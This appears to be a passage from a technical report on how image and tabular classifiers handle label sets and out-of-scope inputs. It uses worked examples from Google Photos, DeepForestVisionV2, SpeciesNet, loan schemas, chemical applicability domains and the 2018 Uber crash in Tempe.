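But this count assumes that every input belongs to one of the K classes. Suppose ten kinds of animal pass the camera and the developer removes the labels for eight of them. The classifier can confuse the remaining two in 2 ways, but it can also give either label to each of the other eight, which adds 16 kinds of mistake. In general, if N kinds of input arrive and K of them have labels, there are K(N − 1) kinds of mistake. If the developer instead merges the ten animals into two broad groups, there are only 2 kinds of mistake, because every animal still has a correct label.

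Dropping classes also limits accuracy. If a share q of the inputs belongs to dropped classes and the system does not reject them, the classifier gets them all wrong, so its accuracy cannot exceed 1 − q. For example, if 30% of inputs belong to dropped classes, a classifier that makes no mistakes on the remaining classes is still only 70% accurate.

Dropping a label is therefore safest when q is close to zero. Android Authority's *Gemini’s camera AI thinks Aussie wildlife are people and cats are raccoons* relays one Australian user's complaint that Google's home cameras kept reporting cats as raccoons. Australia has no wild raccoons, so a label set for that country could leave them out with almost no downside. The penguins that Warden imagines in the Amazon are a similar case. The user also complained that the cameras mistook kangaroos and wallabies for people. A shorter list would not help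 there, because a home camera needs a label for people.

### Why merging cannot raise the error rate

Merging has a guarantee of its own. Let y be the correct specific label for an input x, let f(x) be the label the classifier returns, and let m be the rule that assigns each specific label to a broad one. If f(x) = y, then m(f(x)) = m(y), because the rule gives the same result for the same label. Every correct specific answer therefore becomes a correct broad answer, and any input with a wrong broad answer already had a wrong specific one:

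P(m(f(x)) ≠ m(y)) ≤ P(f(x) ≠ y)

The two sides differ by exactly the share of inputs that the classifier mislabels as another class in the same merged group. The invented results below, for 100 pictures of each animal, give an example.

| Correct label | Returned "chimpanzee" | Returned "baboon" | Returned "goat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 80 | 18 | 2 |
| Baboon | 15 | 82 | 3 |
| Goat | 4 | 6 | 90 |

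The classifier gets 48 of the 300 pictures wrong, or 16%. If the developer merges chimpanzee and baboon into "primate", the 18 chimpanzees it called baboons and the 15 baboons it called chimpanzees become correct. That leaves 15 errors, or 5%, all of them confusions between primates and goats.

Merging labels does not prevent errors that cross the boundary of the merged group, and these may matter most. Michigan Public's *Facebook Apologizes After Its AI Labels Black Men As 'Primates'* (2021) reports that Facebook's software asked people watching a video featuring Black men whether they wanted to see more "videos about primates". Facebook apologised and switched off the whole recommendation feature. A developer who merges gorillas, chimpanzees and monkeys into "primates" removes the confusions among those animals, but the classifier can still insult people by applying the broader label to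 them.

The guarantee applies only to translating a fixed classifier's answers into broader labels. A new network trained on those labels may do worse, because training on few classes can lead it to learn few distinguishing features. In *Few and Fewer* (2024), networks trained from scratch on fewer, more similar classes were less accurate on six of seven image datasets.

It also covers only the plain error rate. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each class, can fall after a merge. A classifier that recognises every chimpanzee and every baboon but no goats has a balanced accuracy of two thirds. Merging the two primates into one class lowers this to one half, even though no answer has got worse.

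A more serious objection is that the gain in accuracy may not reflect a better classifier. Someone who guesses at random among ten equally common labels is right 10% of the time. If the labels are merged into two groups of five, the same guesses are right 50% of the time. *Information-theoretic Classification Accuracy* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) observes that practitioners commonly combine ambiguous labels ad hoc to improve accuracy. The paper proposes a criterion that weighs accuracy against resolution, meaning how many labels the classifier can still tell apart.

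*CLaP* (2025) deals with the same problem in software that divides a stream of sensor readings into distinct states. The software starts with too many provisional states and merges the ones that a classifier confuses. To decide when to stop, it measures how far the classifier's F1 score exceeds the score expected from random guessing. F1 combines the share of a label's predictions that are correct with the share of the class's members that the classifier finds. In an example with nine provisional states, where the correct result takes six merges, this was the only measure compared that rose for exactly six merges and then fell.

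Criteria like these can show that a classifier is unable to make a distinction, but not whether anyone needs it. For example, a biologist counting an endangered monkey species needs the classifier to identify that species, so the label "monkey" doesn't help even when it is accurate.

### How many test cases a label needs

Short label lists also take less work to test, because each class needs its own test pictures. If a classifier mislabels a share p of the pictures in a class, the chance that it gets all of n independent test pictures from that class right is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1% and n at 300, that chance is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A tester who sees no errors in 300 pictures of a class can therefore rule out an error rate of 1% or more for that class, at the 95% confidence level.

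The general rule comes from setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, the answer for large n is about 3/n. At 300 pictures per class, a classifier with two labels needs 600 test pictures, one with ten needs 3,000 and one with 64 needs 19,200. These are minimums, because if the classifier makes a single error on a class, supporting the same claim takes about 470 pictures of that class.

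For rare classes, the pictures needed to test a classifier may not exist. *DeepForestVisionV2* (Magaldi, d'Audiffret and colleagues, 2027) describes a classifier with 61 animal labels for automatic cameras in African forests. Its validation set had fewer than 300 pictures for 17 of the labels, and only 5 pictures of cranes. The classifier recognised all 5 cranes, but a classifier that misses 45% of cranes would still do that about one time in twenty.

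A developer who merges cranes into "bird" can easily find 300 test pictures. But if 290 of them show doves, a perfect result is good evidence of accuracy on doves but very little evidence of accuracy on cranes. The 3/n bound on the error rate applies to the mix of birds in the test, and it may not hold at a riverbank where most of the birds are cranes. The test usually contains no examples of classes the developer has dropped.

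The bound also covers only missed detections. Three hundred pictures of gorillas can show how often a classifier misses a gorilla, but not how often it labels something else "gorilla". Measuring that requires a test on everything else the classifier will receive, and shortening the label list does not make this second test much smaller.

### One label, one action

If there are only a few labels, people can also review what happens after each one. A clinic that uses the US version of IDx-DR can write a procedure for each of its two labels and check that staff follow both. A team with 64 labels is unlikely to write a procedure for each, so many labels will share one.

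This suggests merging labels that lead to the same action and keeping the others separate. A farmer who wants an alarm when primates enter a maize field loses nothing if the classifier confuses chimpanzees with baboons, but merging baboons with goats would make the alarm useless. The rule matters most where a label can end someone's care, as with the limited set of benign labels in DERM, a skin cancer triage system covered in a later section.

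Different people use the same output for different purposes. An ecologist who uses the farmer's camera to study chimpanzees needs a distinction between species that the farmer can do without. Merging labels after classification cannot add errors, so the developer can keep the specific labels inside the system and merge them separately for each user. A developer who trains only on the label "primate" cannot recover the species later.

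### Google Photos

Google launched its Photos app in May 2015. Within a couple of months, Jacky Alciné, a software developer, found that it had labelled photographs of him and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". Google apologised and stopped the app from using the label. Two former employees told The New York Times that the error happened because the training collection contained too few photographs of Black people and Google had not asked enough employees to test the feature before its release (*Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's*, 2023).

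Google said in 2015 that it was working on longer-term fixes. WIRED's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) tested the app with 40,000 images, many of animals. The app found pandas and poodles without trouble but returned no results for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey". Searches for "baboon", "gibbon", "marmoset" and "orangutan" worked. A Google spokesperson confirmed that the company was blocking the four terms.

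In 2023 The New York Times ran a smaller test with 44 images. Google Photos again found most animals but no gorillas, chimpanzees or monkeys, and this time it also found no baboons or orangutans. The block had apparently widened since 2018, although the two tests used different pictures. A Google spokesman told the newspaper that the company was preventing the app from labelling anything as a monkey or ape because the benefit "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Apple's photo app also failed to find most primates, and Apple declined to comment.

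Some evidence suggests that the companies had suppressed the labels in software that could still recognise the animals. When the reporters showed a gorilla to Google Lens, a separate image-search tool, it displayed photographs of other gorillas but did not name the animal. In *Can't find monkeys in photos on my device* (2019), an iPhone user had reported that a search for "monkey" found nothing, but a search for "animals" brought up the monkeys. That user lost less than Google Photos users did, because a broader label still led to the pictures.

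Margaret Mitchell, who joined Google after the incident and co-founded its Ethical AI group, supported removing the label "at least for a while". She argued that people rarely need an app to find a gorilla, and that the insult does serious harm. She also pointed out that with billions of users, even an error that affects one person in a billion will come to light. Testing could never have shown the label to be that safe, because Google would need about 3 billion photographs of people without a single mistake to show an error rate below one in a billion. Blocking the label prevents the error without requiring such a test.

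However, the block also removed the main way for outsiders to find out whether Google had corrected the model, because users cannot report a wrong label they never see. Google says it has improved its technology with more diverse images. Vicente Ordóñez, a computer vision researcher at Rice University, speculated that Google and Apple may now be able to tell people from other primates but do not want to risk another mistake, though outsiders cannot use the apps to check whether the models have improved.

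Similar errors appeared in other Google products. A person who worked at Google at the time told The New York Times that the company's Nest home camera mistook some Black people for animals in internal testing, and that Google fixed the problem before release. AlgorithmWatch's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* reports that in 2020 a Google image labelling service labelled a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer "gun". Blocking "gorilla" in Google Photos could not have prevented either error, though errors in other products don't show that the Photos model was still making its old mistake.

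A block on words is also easy to get around. In the 2018 test, searches found capuchin and colobus monkeys if they left out the word "monkey". Google Photos may still have the same weakness with pictures of cannabis. Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) reports one user's complaint that searches for "weed" and "cannabis" return nothing, while "hemp" brings up the pictures.

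It is unclear whether the block on primates is still in place, and nobody seems to have published a systematic test since 2023. Museum of Failure's *Google PHOTOS*, an undated exhibit text, describes the block as still active "nearly a decade later" but mentions no new test. Google now offers the classic keyword search and Ask Photos, an opt-in conversational search that uses its Gemini models. Shah (2026), in *Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature*, reports complaints that Ask Photos struggles to find things like a monkey at the zoo. Those users were unhappy with the search in general, so the cause may just be poor search.

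### DeepForestVisionV2

DeepForestVision, the predecessor of the classifier with 61 animal labels, had the opposite problem. Its 35 labels were designed for ground-level cameras under dense forest. When ecologists began to place cameras on riverbanks, in clearings and at the edges of parks, "bird" and "monkey" were too broad, and some common animals had no label.

DeepForestVisionV2 has 64 labels, 61 for animals plus human, vehicle and blank. Twenty-six of the animal labels are more specific versions of old ones. "Bird" became 12 labels, and the endangered red-capped mangabey no longer shares a label with the red colobus. Another six cover animals that the old version had no label for: cattle, dogs, goats, hippopotamuses, otters and the sitatunga, a swamp antelope.

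Magaldi and colleagues compared the two versions on three sets of videos from Kibale National Park in Uganda.

| Location | Videos | Accuracy, 35 labels | Accuracy, 64 labels | Balanced accuracy, 35 labels | Balanced accuracy, 64 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest interior | 17,899 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Riverbanks | 1,016 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Park edge | 146 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.86 |

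The researchers scored each version on its own labels, which gave the older one an easier task. Translating the new version's answers into the old labels could only maintain or raise its accuracy. The new version is therefore at least about as good at the old task in the forest interior, and at worst roughly one percentage point behind on the riverbanks. It also identified more kinds of animal, 29 instead of 22 in the interior and 9 instead of 4 on the riverbanks.

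Overall accuracy is a poor measure of the new labels, because few of the videos show the animals they cover. The interior had 470 such videos, under 3% of the total, and the new labels did fairly well on them, with F1 scores of 0.78 to 0.79 for the main groups. The riverbanks had only 35. The F1 score there was 0.53 for the birds and 0.44 for hippopotamuses and otters, so the new labels were often wrong in one of the places that had motivated them. Magaldi and colleagues say the riverbank set is small and needs footage from more cameras and seasons.

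Some of the new labels are unreliable everywhere. In the validation collection, which covers many countries, only 40% of the "potto" predictions were correct. The potto is a small nocturnal primate, and the developers had just 162 training images of it. An ecologist might do better to merge "potto" back into the old label, which covered pottos and galagos together.

At the park edge, nearly all of the old version's errors came from a missing label. It had no label for goats, which appeared in 50 of the 146 videos. Here q is 34%, so the old version's accuracy could not exceed 66%. It reached 62% overall and about 94% on the 96 videos of primates.

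Magaldi and colleagues also used these videos to simulate an alarm against crop raiding that should go off for primates but not for goats.

| Version | Correct alarms | Missed primates | False alarms from goats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 labels | 93 | 3 | 11 |
| 64 labels | 91 | 5 | 0 |

The old version mislabeled all 50 goats, but only 11 of them set off the alarm. It labeled the other 39 as something other than a primate, which did no harm for this purpose. Judged by whether the action was correct, the old version was right for 132 of the 146 videos (90%) and the new one for 141 (97%), a much smaller gap than the one between 62% and 86%.

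The better version for a farmer depends on how much harm each error does. The new one avoids 11 false alarms but misses 2 more primates, so on these counts the old one is better if a missed primate does more than 5.5 times as much harm as a false alarm. The difference between 3 and 5 missed primates could easily be due to chance. The result for goats is more convincing, but zero errors in 50 videos only rules out a false alarm rate above about 6%. Even that assumes the videos are independent, which is doubtful if the same herds keep passing the same cameras.

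The comparison has other limits. The developers ran it themselves. About two thirds of the training videos came from the same project as the test videos, so performance in other parks may be worse. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the label set, because adding a label for goats requires adding pictures of goats to the training data.

Those pictures may matter more than the label on the screen. The alarm needs only two outputs, "primate" and "anything else", but the classifier has to learn what goats look like before it can reliably put them in the second group. The developers can therefore train on many classes and show the farmer only two. They cannot train on everything that might walk past, though. None of the 64 labels is for sheep, so the classifier would label a flock at the same park edge as some other animal unless a gate rejected the image.

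## Written rules for inputs outside the scope

The simplest gates are rules that people write in advance. A written rule has a condition that software or staff can check and a fixed consequence, such as "if the file is not a photograph, return no label". A learned gate instead uses examples to compute a score and compares it with a threshold. Anyone can work out what a written rule will do with a given input by reading the rule, which is much harder with a learned score.

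The textbook chapter *Safety* uses the term "guardrails" for controls outside the model that prevent unsafe actions. It borrows a comparison from Nancy Leveson, a writer on safety engineering. Thicker walls make a tank of flammable gas less likely to burst, but if it does burst, the pressure may be higher and the explosion worse. A valve that releases gas in time makes the tank safe even with thinner walls. Improving a classifier's accuracy is like thickening the walls, and adding a rule is like fitting the valve. The comparison slightly overstates the protection rules give, because a valve responds to the pressure itself, whereas a rule often has to rely on a stand-in for the danger, such as the camera model named in a file.

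### Where a rule can act

An input rule runs before the classifier. It might check that the file is an image, that the picture is sharp enough, that the patient is at least 22, or that the camera is in a country where the developers have tested the system. IDx-DR checks image quality at this stage, and the makers of DERM exclude some skin lesions before the classifier assesses them. Input rules can catch inputs that look ordinary, like the clear cat photo from the unapproved camera, but they depend on the accompanying information. If a messaging app has removed the camera model from the file, the rule's author has to decide whether to refuse the file or let it through.

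A variable rule checks one of the classifier's input values, such as a patient's blood pressure or an applicant's income. These rules matter most for tabular data, where each case is a row and each variable is a column.

An output rule runs after the classifier and checks its label, its score, or whether the label fits the circumstances. Developers can often use the same fact in an input rule or an output rule, with very different effects on coverage. A wildlife project could refuse every picture from outside Uganda, or accept pictures from anywhere and refuse only the labels of animals that don't live where the picture was taken. With the output rule, the project can label more pictures, but a wrong label gets through whenever the animal it names lives there.

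### Rows with something new, missing or extreme

Suppose a bank uses a classifier to label loan applications "likely to repay" or "unlikely to repay". The developers trained it on past applications that recorded age, yearly income, type of employment and years at the current address. They can write a data schema that lists each variable's type, unit, allowed categories and allowed range, and whether its value may be missing. Software then checks every new application against the schema. This check can catch only three of the four kinds of application that cause problems.

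Suppose an applicant enters "delivery rider" as her employment, a category that appears in no past application. Classifiers work with numbers, so developers often give each known category its own column, with a 1 in the matching column and a 0 in the others. A new category may then get a 0 in every column. Developers also commonly leave out the column for one category, the baseline, so that a row of zeros represents it. If the baseline is "salaried employee", the classifier treats the rider as a salaried employee and gives no error message.

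A missing income value on a bank application may mean that the applicant has no income, that he did not want to disclose it, or that the bank's software lost the number.

**A value beyond the training range.** The highest income in the training data was 250,000 pounds, and a new applicant enters 2,400,000. She may be very rich, or she may earn 24,000 pounds and have entered the amount in pence. A linear model extends its trend to the new value, however distant. A decision tree's thresholds all lie within the training range, so it treats the new value like the highest income in the training data.

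Sometimes a relevant variable was never recorded. Suppose a bank applicant learned yesterday that her employer is closing. Her row is complete and every value is normal, so neither a schema check nor any other rule on the existing columns can flag it. The bank can add a question to the form or let the employee who talks to the applicant stop the case.

For the three problems that a schema can catch, the developers choose among four common responses.

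| Response | What the system does | Error it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Returns no label and reports the reason | Poor service to the people it refuses, because accuracy figures usually leave them out |
| Clip | Replaces an extreme value with the nearest allowed one | A wrong unit or a typing mistake |
| Impute | Fills a gap with a typical value, such as the median | A reason for the gap that affects the answer, or a broken data feed |
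| Map to "unknown" | Puts the value in a reserved category | Differences between the cases in that category, or a lack of training examples for it |

Clipping turns the income of 2,400,000 into 250,000, so the applicant who earns 24,000 pounds looks like one of the richest people in the training data. A refusal would send the form to a clerk, who could spot the mistake. Clipping makes more sense when all values above the limit mean much the same thing, as may be true when an applicant has lived at one address for 60 years.

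The harm from imputing a missing value depends on why it is missing. Suppose 500 loan applicants leave their income blank and 30% of them later fail to repay, compared with 6% of applicants with a median income. If the bank fills in the median, and the applicants are otherwise similar, the classifier will predict about 30 failures in this group, but 150 will occur. Adding a column that records whether the income was missing lets the classifier learn the difference, provided that people in the training data left the field blank for the same reasons.

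A broken data feed is worse because it may leave every income blank. If missing incomes are imputed, each row still looks valid and the classifier keeps returning labels, so the schema needs a rule for the whole day's data as well as for single rows, such as an alarm when more than 10% of incomes are blank.

The effect of an "unknown" category depends on the training data, even if the category sounds like the most honest choice. If all past customers with an "unknown" employment type came from one branch that skipped the question, the classifier has learned how that branch's customers repay and will apply that pattern to the delivery rider. If no training row had the category, the classifier has learned nothing about it.

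### The applicability domain in chemistry

Range rules check one variable at a time, and chemists have long needed better rules. They use statistical models to predict a compound's properties, such as its toxicity to fish, from descriptors, which are numbers that describe its molecules. A model's applicability domain is the set of compounds for which its developers consider its predictions reliable. This is close to what this report calls scope, but it is defined through the descriptors.

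The simplest version is a range box. The developers record the lowest and highest value of each descriptor in the training data, and a new compound is in the domain if all its values fall within these ranges. With two descriptors the domain is a rectangle, but training compounds rarely fill it. For example, large molecules tend to be greasy, so the corner for large molecules that aren't greasy may be empty.

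Leverage takes such patterns into account. For a new compound it is

h = x(X′X)⁻¹x′

X is a table with one row for each of the n training compounds. Each row has a 1 followed by the compound's p descriptors, and x is the same kind of row for the new compound. X′ and x′ are X and x with rows and columns swapped, and the exponent −1 means the matrix inverse. Leverage increases with distance from the centre of the training data, and it grows fastest in the directions in which the training compounds vary least. The average leverage of the training compounds is always (p + 1)/n, and the usual warning level is three times this average, 3(p + 1)/n.

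Take 20 invented training compounds with two descriptors. One is molecular weight and the other is log P, which is higher for compounds that dissolve more easily in fatty substances than in water. There are four compounds at each of the weights 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500. Two of the four have a log P half a unit above their weight in hundreds, and two have one half a unit below. The range box therefore runs from 100 to 500 for weight and from 0.5 to 5.5 for log P. The warning level is 3 × 3/20 = 0.45. For these data, with w for weight in hundreds and L for log P, the leverage formula simplifies to

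h = 1/20 + (w − 3)²/40 + (L − w)²/5

A new compound has a weight of 400 and a log P of 2. Both values are well inside the training ranges, but every training compound of that weight had a log P of 3.5 or 4.5. Its leverage is 0.05 + 0.025 + 0.8 = 0.875, almost twice the warning level.

| Compound | Weight | Log P | Inside the range box? | Leverage | Below 0.45? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 300 | 3.5 | Yes | 0.10 | Yes |
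| Unusual combination | 400 | 2.0 | Yes | 0.875 | No |
| Slightly too heavy | 520 | 5.2 | No | 0.17 | Yes |

The two rules disagree about the last two compounds, and leverage seems to give the more sensible answer for both. The compound with a weight of 520 continues the pattern in the training data, while the unusual combination breaks it. If the model is a linear regression, the uncertainty of its average prediction at a point is proportional to the square root of the leverage h, so it is about three times as large for the unusual combination as for the typical compound. This assumes that the linear relationship still holds for the unusual combination, which can't be checked with the training data.

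Leverage can also miss unfamiliar compounds, because it measures distance from the centre of the training data and not from the nearest training compound. If half the training compounds weighed 100 and half weighed 500, a compound weighing 300 could be at the centre and have the lowest possible leverage, though nothing like it was in the training data. The warning level is also only a convention. With nine training compounds and two descriptors, it equals 1, the highest leverage a training compound can have.

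Like the bank's schema, leverage uses only the recorded variables. Two compounds can have the same weight and log P while only one contains a chemical group that reacts with living tissue. If no descriptor records that group, both compounds get the same leverage and the same prediction.

### The decision order of SpeciesNet

Photographs have no short list of descriptors to check, so developers often write rules for the outputs instead. A well-documented example is SpeciesNet, a Google system for automatic wildlife cameras that combines two neural networks. The first, a detector called MegaDetector, draws boxes around animals, humans and vehicles but does not identify species. The second, a classifier, then chooses among 2,498 labels, according to *Where wild things roam* (Birch and Morris, 2026). The labels include species, broader groups such as the cat family, and "blank" for a picture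 with no animal. Most versions of the classifier work from the part of the picture inside the detector's box.

According to its documentation, Google's *SpeciesNet* turns these outputs into one label for each picture by applying the following rules in order and stopping at the first one that produces an answer.

1. **Human or vehicle.** If the detector is highly confident that there is a human or a vehicle, the system returns that label, whatever the classifier's answer. If the detector is less confident, the system returns the label only if the classifier also has human or vehicle among its top five with a reasonable score.
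2. **Blank.** The system returns "blank" if the classifier gives that label a high score and the detector has found little or no sign of an animal. If the classifier's score for "blank" is above 0.99, the detector's result no longer matters.
3. **Geographic exclusion.** If the top label is an animal, the user has supplied a location, and the system's list excludes that species there, the system replaces the species with a broader group that the list allows.
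4. **Roll-up.** If the classifier's score for a species is too low, the system moves up through genus, family, order, class and kingdom until it reaches a group with a good enough score.
5. **"Animal".** If no group qualifies but the detector is reasonably confident that there is an animal, the system returns "animal".
6. **"Unknown".** If no other rule applies, the system returns "unknown".

Google designed the order mainly to reduce the time people spend reviewing pictures, but it also considers missing an animal potentially worse than naming the wrong species. In the standard version, the classifier examines only the detector's box, so a very high score for "blank" may mean that the detector drew a box around a tree stump. This helps explain the 0.99 rule, which otherwise seems to conflict with Google's concern about missed animals because it can discard a picture in which the detector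 found one.

Google warns that the system may predict a kangaroo for a picture from England if it has no location. Suppose a camera in England photographs a hare sitting upright. The detector finds an animal and no human or vehicle, and the classifier gives 0.90 to red kangaroo and 0.04 to hare, so the human and blank rules do not apply. If the user has supplied the United Kingdom's country code, the geographic rule excludes the kangaroo. The system then looks for a broader group, and if the list also excludes the kangaroo's genus, family and order, it returns "mammal".

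"Mammal" is correct, even though the classifier was confident in a wrong label. Its next-best label, "hare", would have been more useful here, but the next-best label can also be wrong, as "baboon" was for the goat picture. If the user forgets to enter the location, the geographic rule doesn't run and the picture is probably labeled "red kangaroo".

The same rule makes a mistake if the animal is a kangaroo that escaped from a zoo. *Automated wildlife identification from ALA camera-trap images using SpeciesNet* (Sharma and Zhao, 2026) warns that geographic exclusion can remove correct labels for escaped or introduced animals, and advises switching it off in such cases. SpeciesNet still keeps the classifier's top five raw labels in its output file, along with a note of which component produced the final answer. An ecologist can search these labels for kangaroos, but she would first have to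 suspect that there might be one.

### What the rules did with 13 pictures

Sharma and Zhao's tutorial shows the raw and final labels for 13 pictures from Queensland, Australia. The pictures come from records of feral pigs and cats. Most show pigs, which SpeciesNet labels "wild boar".

| Final label | Pictures | Classifier's top label and score |
|---|---|---|
| Wild boar | 8 | Wild boar, 0.66 to 0.99 |
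| Pig family | 1 | Wild boar, 0.62 |
| Even-toed hoofed mammals | 2 | Wild boar, 0.40; large-antlered muntjac, 0.21 |
| Mammal | 1 | Domestic dog, 0.44 |
| No result | 1 | Blank, 0.72 |

The large-antlered muntjac is a deer, and deer and pigs belong to the same order, the even-toed hoofed mammals. If the picture showed a pig, the roll-up replaced a wrong species with the correct order. It also made two apparently correct "wild boar" labels less specific. The threshold for a species label in this run seems to lie between 0.62, which was too low, and 0.66, which was high enough.

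The tutorial recommends the geographic rule, which is on by default, but the code it shows never supplies the country the rule needs, so the rule does nothing. The muntjac label disappeared only because its score was low. With a score of 0.95, it would probably have become the final answer.

Geographic rules also cannot help with local species that have no label. Birch and Morris report that the Wildlife Observatory of Australia trained its own version of SpeciesNet on animals missing from the 2,498 labels, such as the musky rat-kangaroo. If the standard version confidently mistakes a musky rat-kangaroo for another Australian mammal, the rule accepts the label because it is plausible for Australia.

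On Google's test pictures, SpeciesNet detected 99.4% of the images with animals and gave a species label 83% of the time, and 94.5% of those labels were correct. The cautious rules left the other 17% without a species label, so anyone who needs the species has to look at those pictures again.

### Recovering species from the coarse labels

Markoff and Galaktionovs (2025) address that extra work in *Hierarchical Re-Classification*. They ran SpeciesNet on 4,018 pictures of African savanna animals, which contained 15,031 detections. SpeciesNet labelled 4,041 of the detections (27%) as "animal" (2,862), "blank" (891) or "mammal" (288).

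Their method starts with another written rule, which returns "bird" if at least three of the classifier's top five raw labels are birds and their scores total at least 0.3. This rule recovered 761 birds from the "animal" and "blank" labels with 96.8% accuracy. It works because a classifier can split its probability among several similar bird species, so no species scores high even when the picture almost certainly shows a bird.

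For other animals, the researchers used detections with confident SpeciesNet labels as reference examples. A second network converted each picture into a list of numbers, and the system compared the list for each doubtful picture with the average for each reference group. The system accepted a new label if the picture was close enough to a group and the new label fitted the old one, so a picture labelled "mammal" could be relabelled as a zebra but not as an ostrich.

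| SpeciesNet label | New labels | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 341 | 334 | 97.9% |
| Mammal | 81 | 79 | 97.5% |
| Blank | 34 | 27 | 79.4% |
| Total | 456 | 440 | 96.5% |

Of the 456 new labels, 296 (64.9%) named a species. So SpeciesNet's rules had hidden some species that software could recover, and some of the "blank" detections contained animals. But even counting the birds, the method changed less than a third of the 4,041 coarse labels, and the 96.5% applies only to the detections it relabeled.

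There are other reasons for caution. Markoff and Galaktionovs are the chief technology officer and chief executive of Animal Detect, which uses the method in its product, and they checked the new labels themselves. They also chose the acceptance threshold to keep accuracy above 95%, so the 96.5% result may partly reflect that choice. The test covered one dataset, and savanna animals such as giraffes and zebras may be easier to tell apart than small forest antelopes.

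Google's *SpeciesNet* documentation lists the same decision rules in the same order for the current version as for the older package release 4.0.3, although Google has updated the model files. The current documentation adds a recommendation to use a different program for videos and for pictures with several species, because the standard program classifies only the most confident detection in each picture. The other program labels every detection separately and uses only the geographic and roll-up rules. Researchers who report using SpeciesNet may therefore have applied all six rules or only two.

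### "Other" in the Tempe crash

A picture that SpeciesNet labels "unknown" can wait until someone has time to look at it, but a car approaching an unknown object has to respond immediately. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test vehicle from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated.

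Uber had written rules for the conditions in which the system could drive, and the trip met all of them. The software would engage only on roads the company had mapped, including this one. Uber allowed speeds of up to 45 mph, night driving and most weather, and the car was travelling at about 45 mph on a dry, lit road. A pedestrian in the road was also easy to foresee. The central reservation had signs against crossing, but it had a brick pattern that looked like a path.

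The system could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", its catch-all class, and used the label to predict where the object would go. It normally gave a vehicle or bicycle in a lane the goal of travelling along that lane, and combined this goal with the object's earlier positions. It gave objects labelled "other" no goal, assumed they would stay where they were, and treated them as possible obstacles only if they were already directly in the car's path.

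Every change of label also discarded the object's earlier positions. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical report from the same investigation, gives the sequence.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | In the car's path? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None | No |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, a laser scanner) | Stays still | No |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still | No |
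| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | No |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between staying still and the left lane | No |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still | No |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left | No |
| 1.5 | Other | Stays still | Partly |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Fully |

The report's text gives the system's first label for the pedestrian as "other", but its table and the NTSB's final report give it as "vehicle". The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and never predicted that she would walk across the road. Whenever the label changed, the system treated her as a new object with no history of movement. When a label lasted long enough to build up some history, the system used the goal attached to that label and predicted that she would move along the lane.

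The system had a pedestrian label, but it might not have been enough, because pedestrians away from a crossing also got no explicit goal. The final report says the system might still have predicted a crossing path from a person's speed if it had labelled them a pedestrian continuously. The technical report says the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians" and gives the missing crosswalk as the reason the system never labelled her a pedestrian. The two accounts suggest that Uber's software could handle a pedestrian away from a crossing only if the label stayed stable, which it did not do in this case.

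A correct prediction 2.6 seconds before impact could have let the car stop in time. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the car was then about 50 metres from the point of impact and needed about 42 metres to stop within the system's normal braking limits. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it was too late for a full stop. The system then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard, because Uber was worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard for no reason. It alerted the operator only 0.2 seconds before impact.

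The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road, rather than the labels, as the probable cause. She had been looking at a phone that was streaming a television show. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the impact. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators as contributing factors, and criticised the company for switching off Volvo's own emergency braking without fully replacing it. The catch-all class gave little protection in this crash, but a better one alone might not have saved the woman's life.

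A safe default action has to be tolerable for the worst thing that might receive the catch-all label. On a road, "other" could be a person about to step in front of the car, and "assume it stays still" is then close to the worst possible guess. The system could instead have predicted the object's path from its measured movement, which doesn't require a label, or slowed the car until the label stopped changing. Both would cause some unnecessary braking for objects such as drifting plastic bags, and unnecessary hard braking can itself cause a crash.

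After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and removed the one-second suppression. Uber replayed the sensor data through the new version and reported that it would have labelled the woman a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and begun braking more than 4 seconds before. The new version included other changes, so the result does not isolate the effect of keeping the positions. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms, but its test cars were driving at no more than 25 mph, so this does not show whether false alarms would increase at the speed of the crash.

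## Detecting unfamiliar inputs from the model's own scores

Written rules rely on facts that someone can check, and many unfamiliar inputs have no such fact to set them apart. A photograph of a sheep may come from an approved camera, in the right country and at an approved time, and so pass every rule and reach a classifier that has no label for sheep. Developers therefore also use learned gates, which can compute scores from the classifier's own outputs or internal features.

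### Three ways to compute a score

The simplest score is the one behind the confidence threshold in the first section, the highest softmax probability:

s(x) = max(p₁, …, p_K)

Li and colleagues trace this method to a 2016 proposal by Hendrycks and Gimpel, and note that it is still competitive with far more elaborate ones. A related method, the energy score, keeps the overall level of the raw scores, which softmax discards. In its simplest form it is log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)). Softmax gives both the clear cat, with raw scores of 5 and 2, and the aeroplane, with −4 and −7, a top probability of 0.953, but the energy score is 5.05 for the cat and −3.95 for the aeroplane. The energy score can't distinguish the cat from an aeroplane whose raw scores are also 5 and 2.

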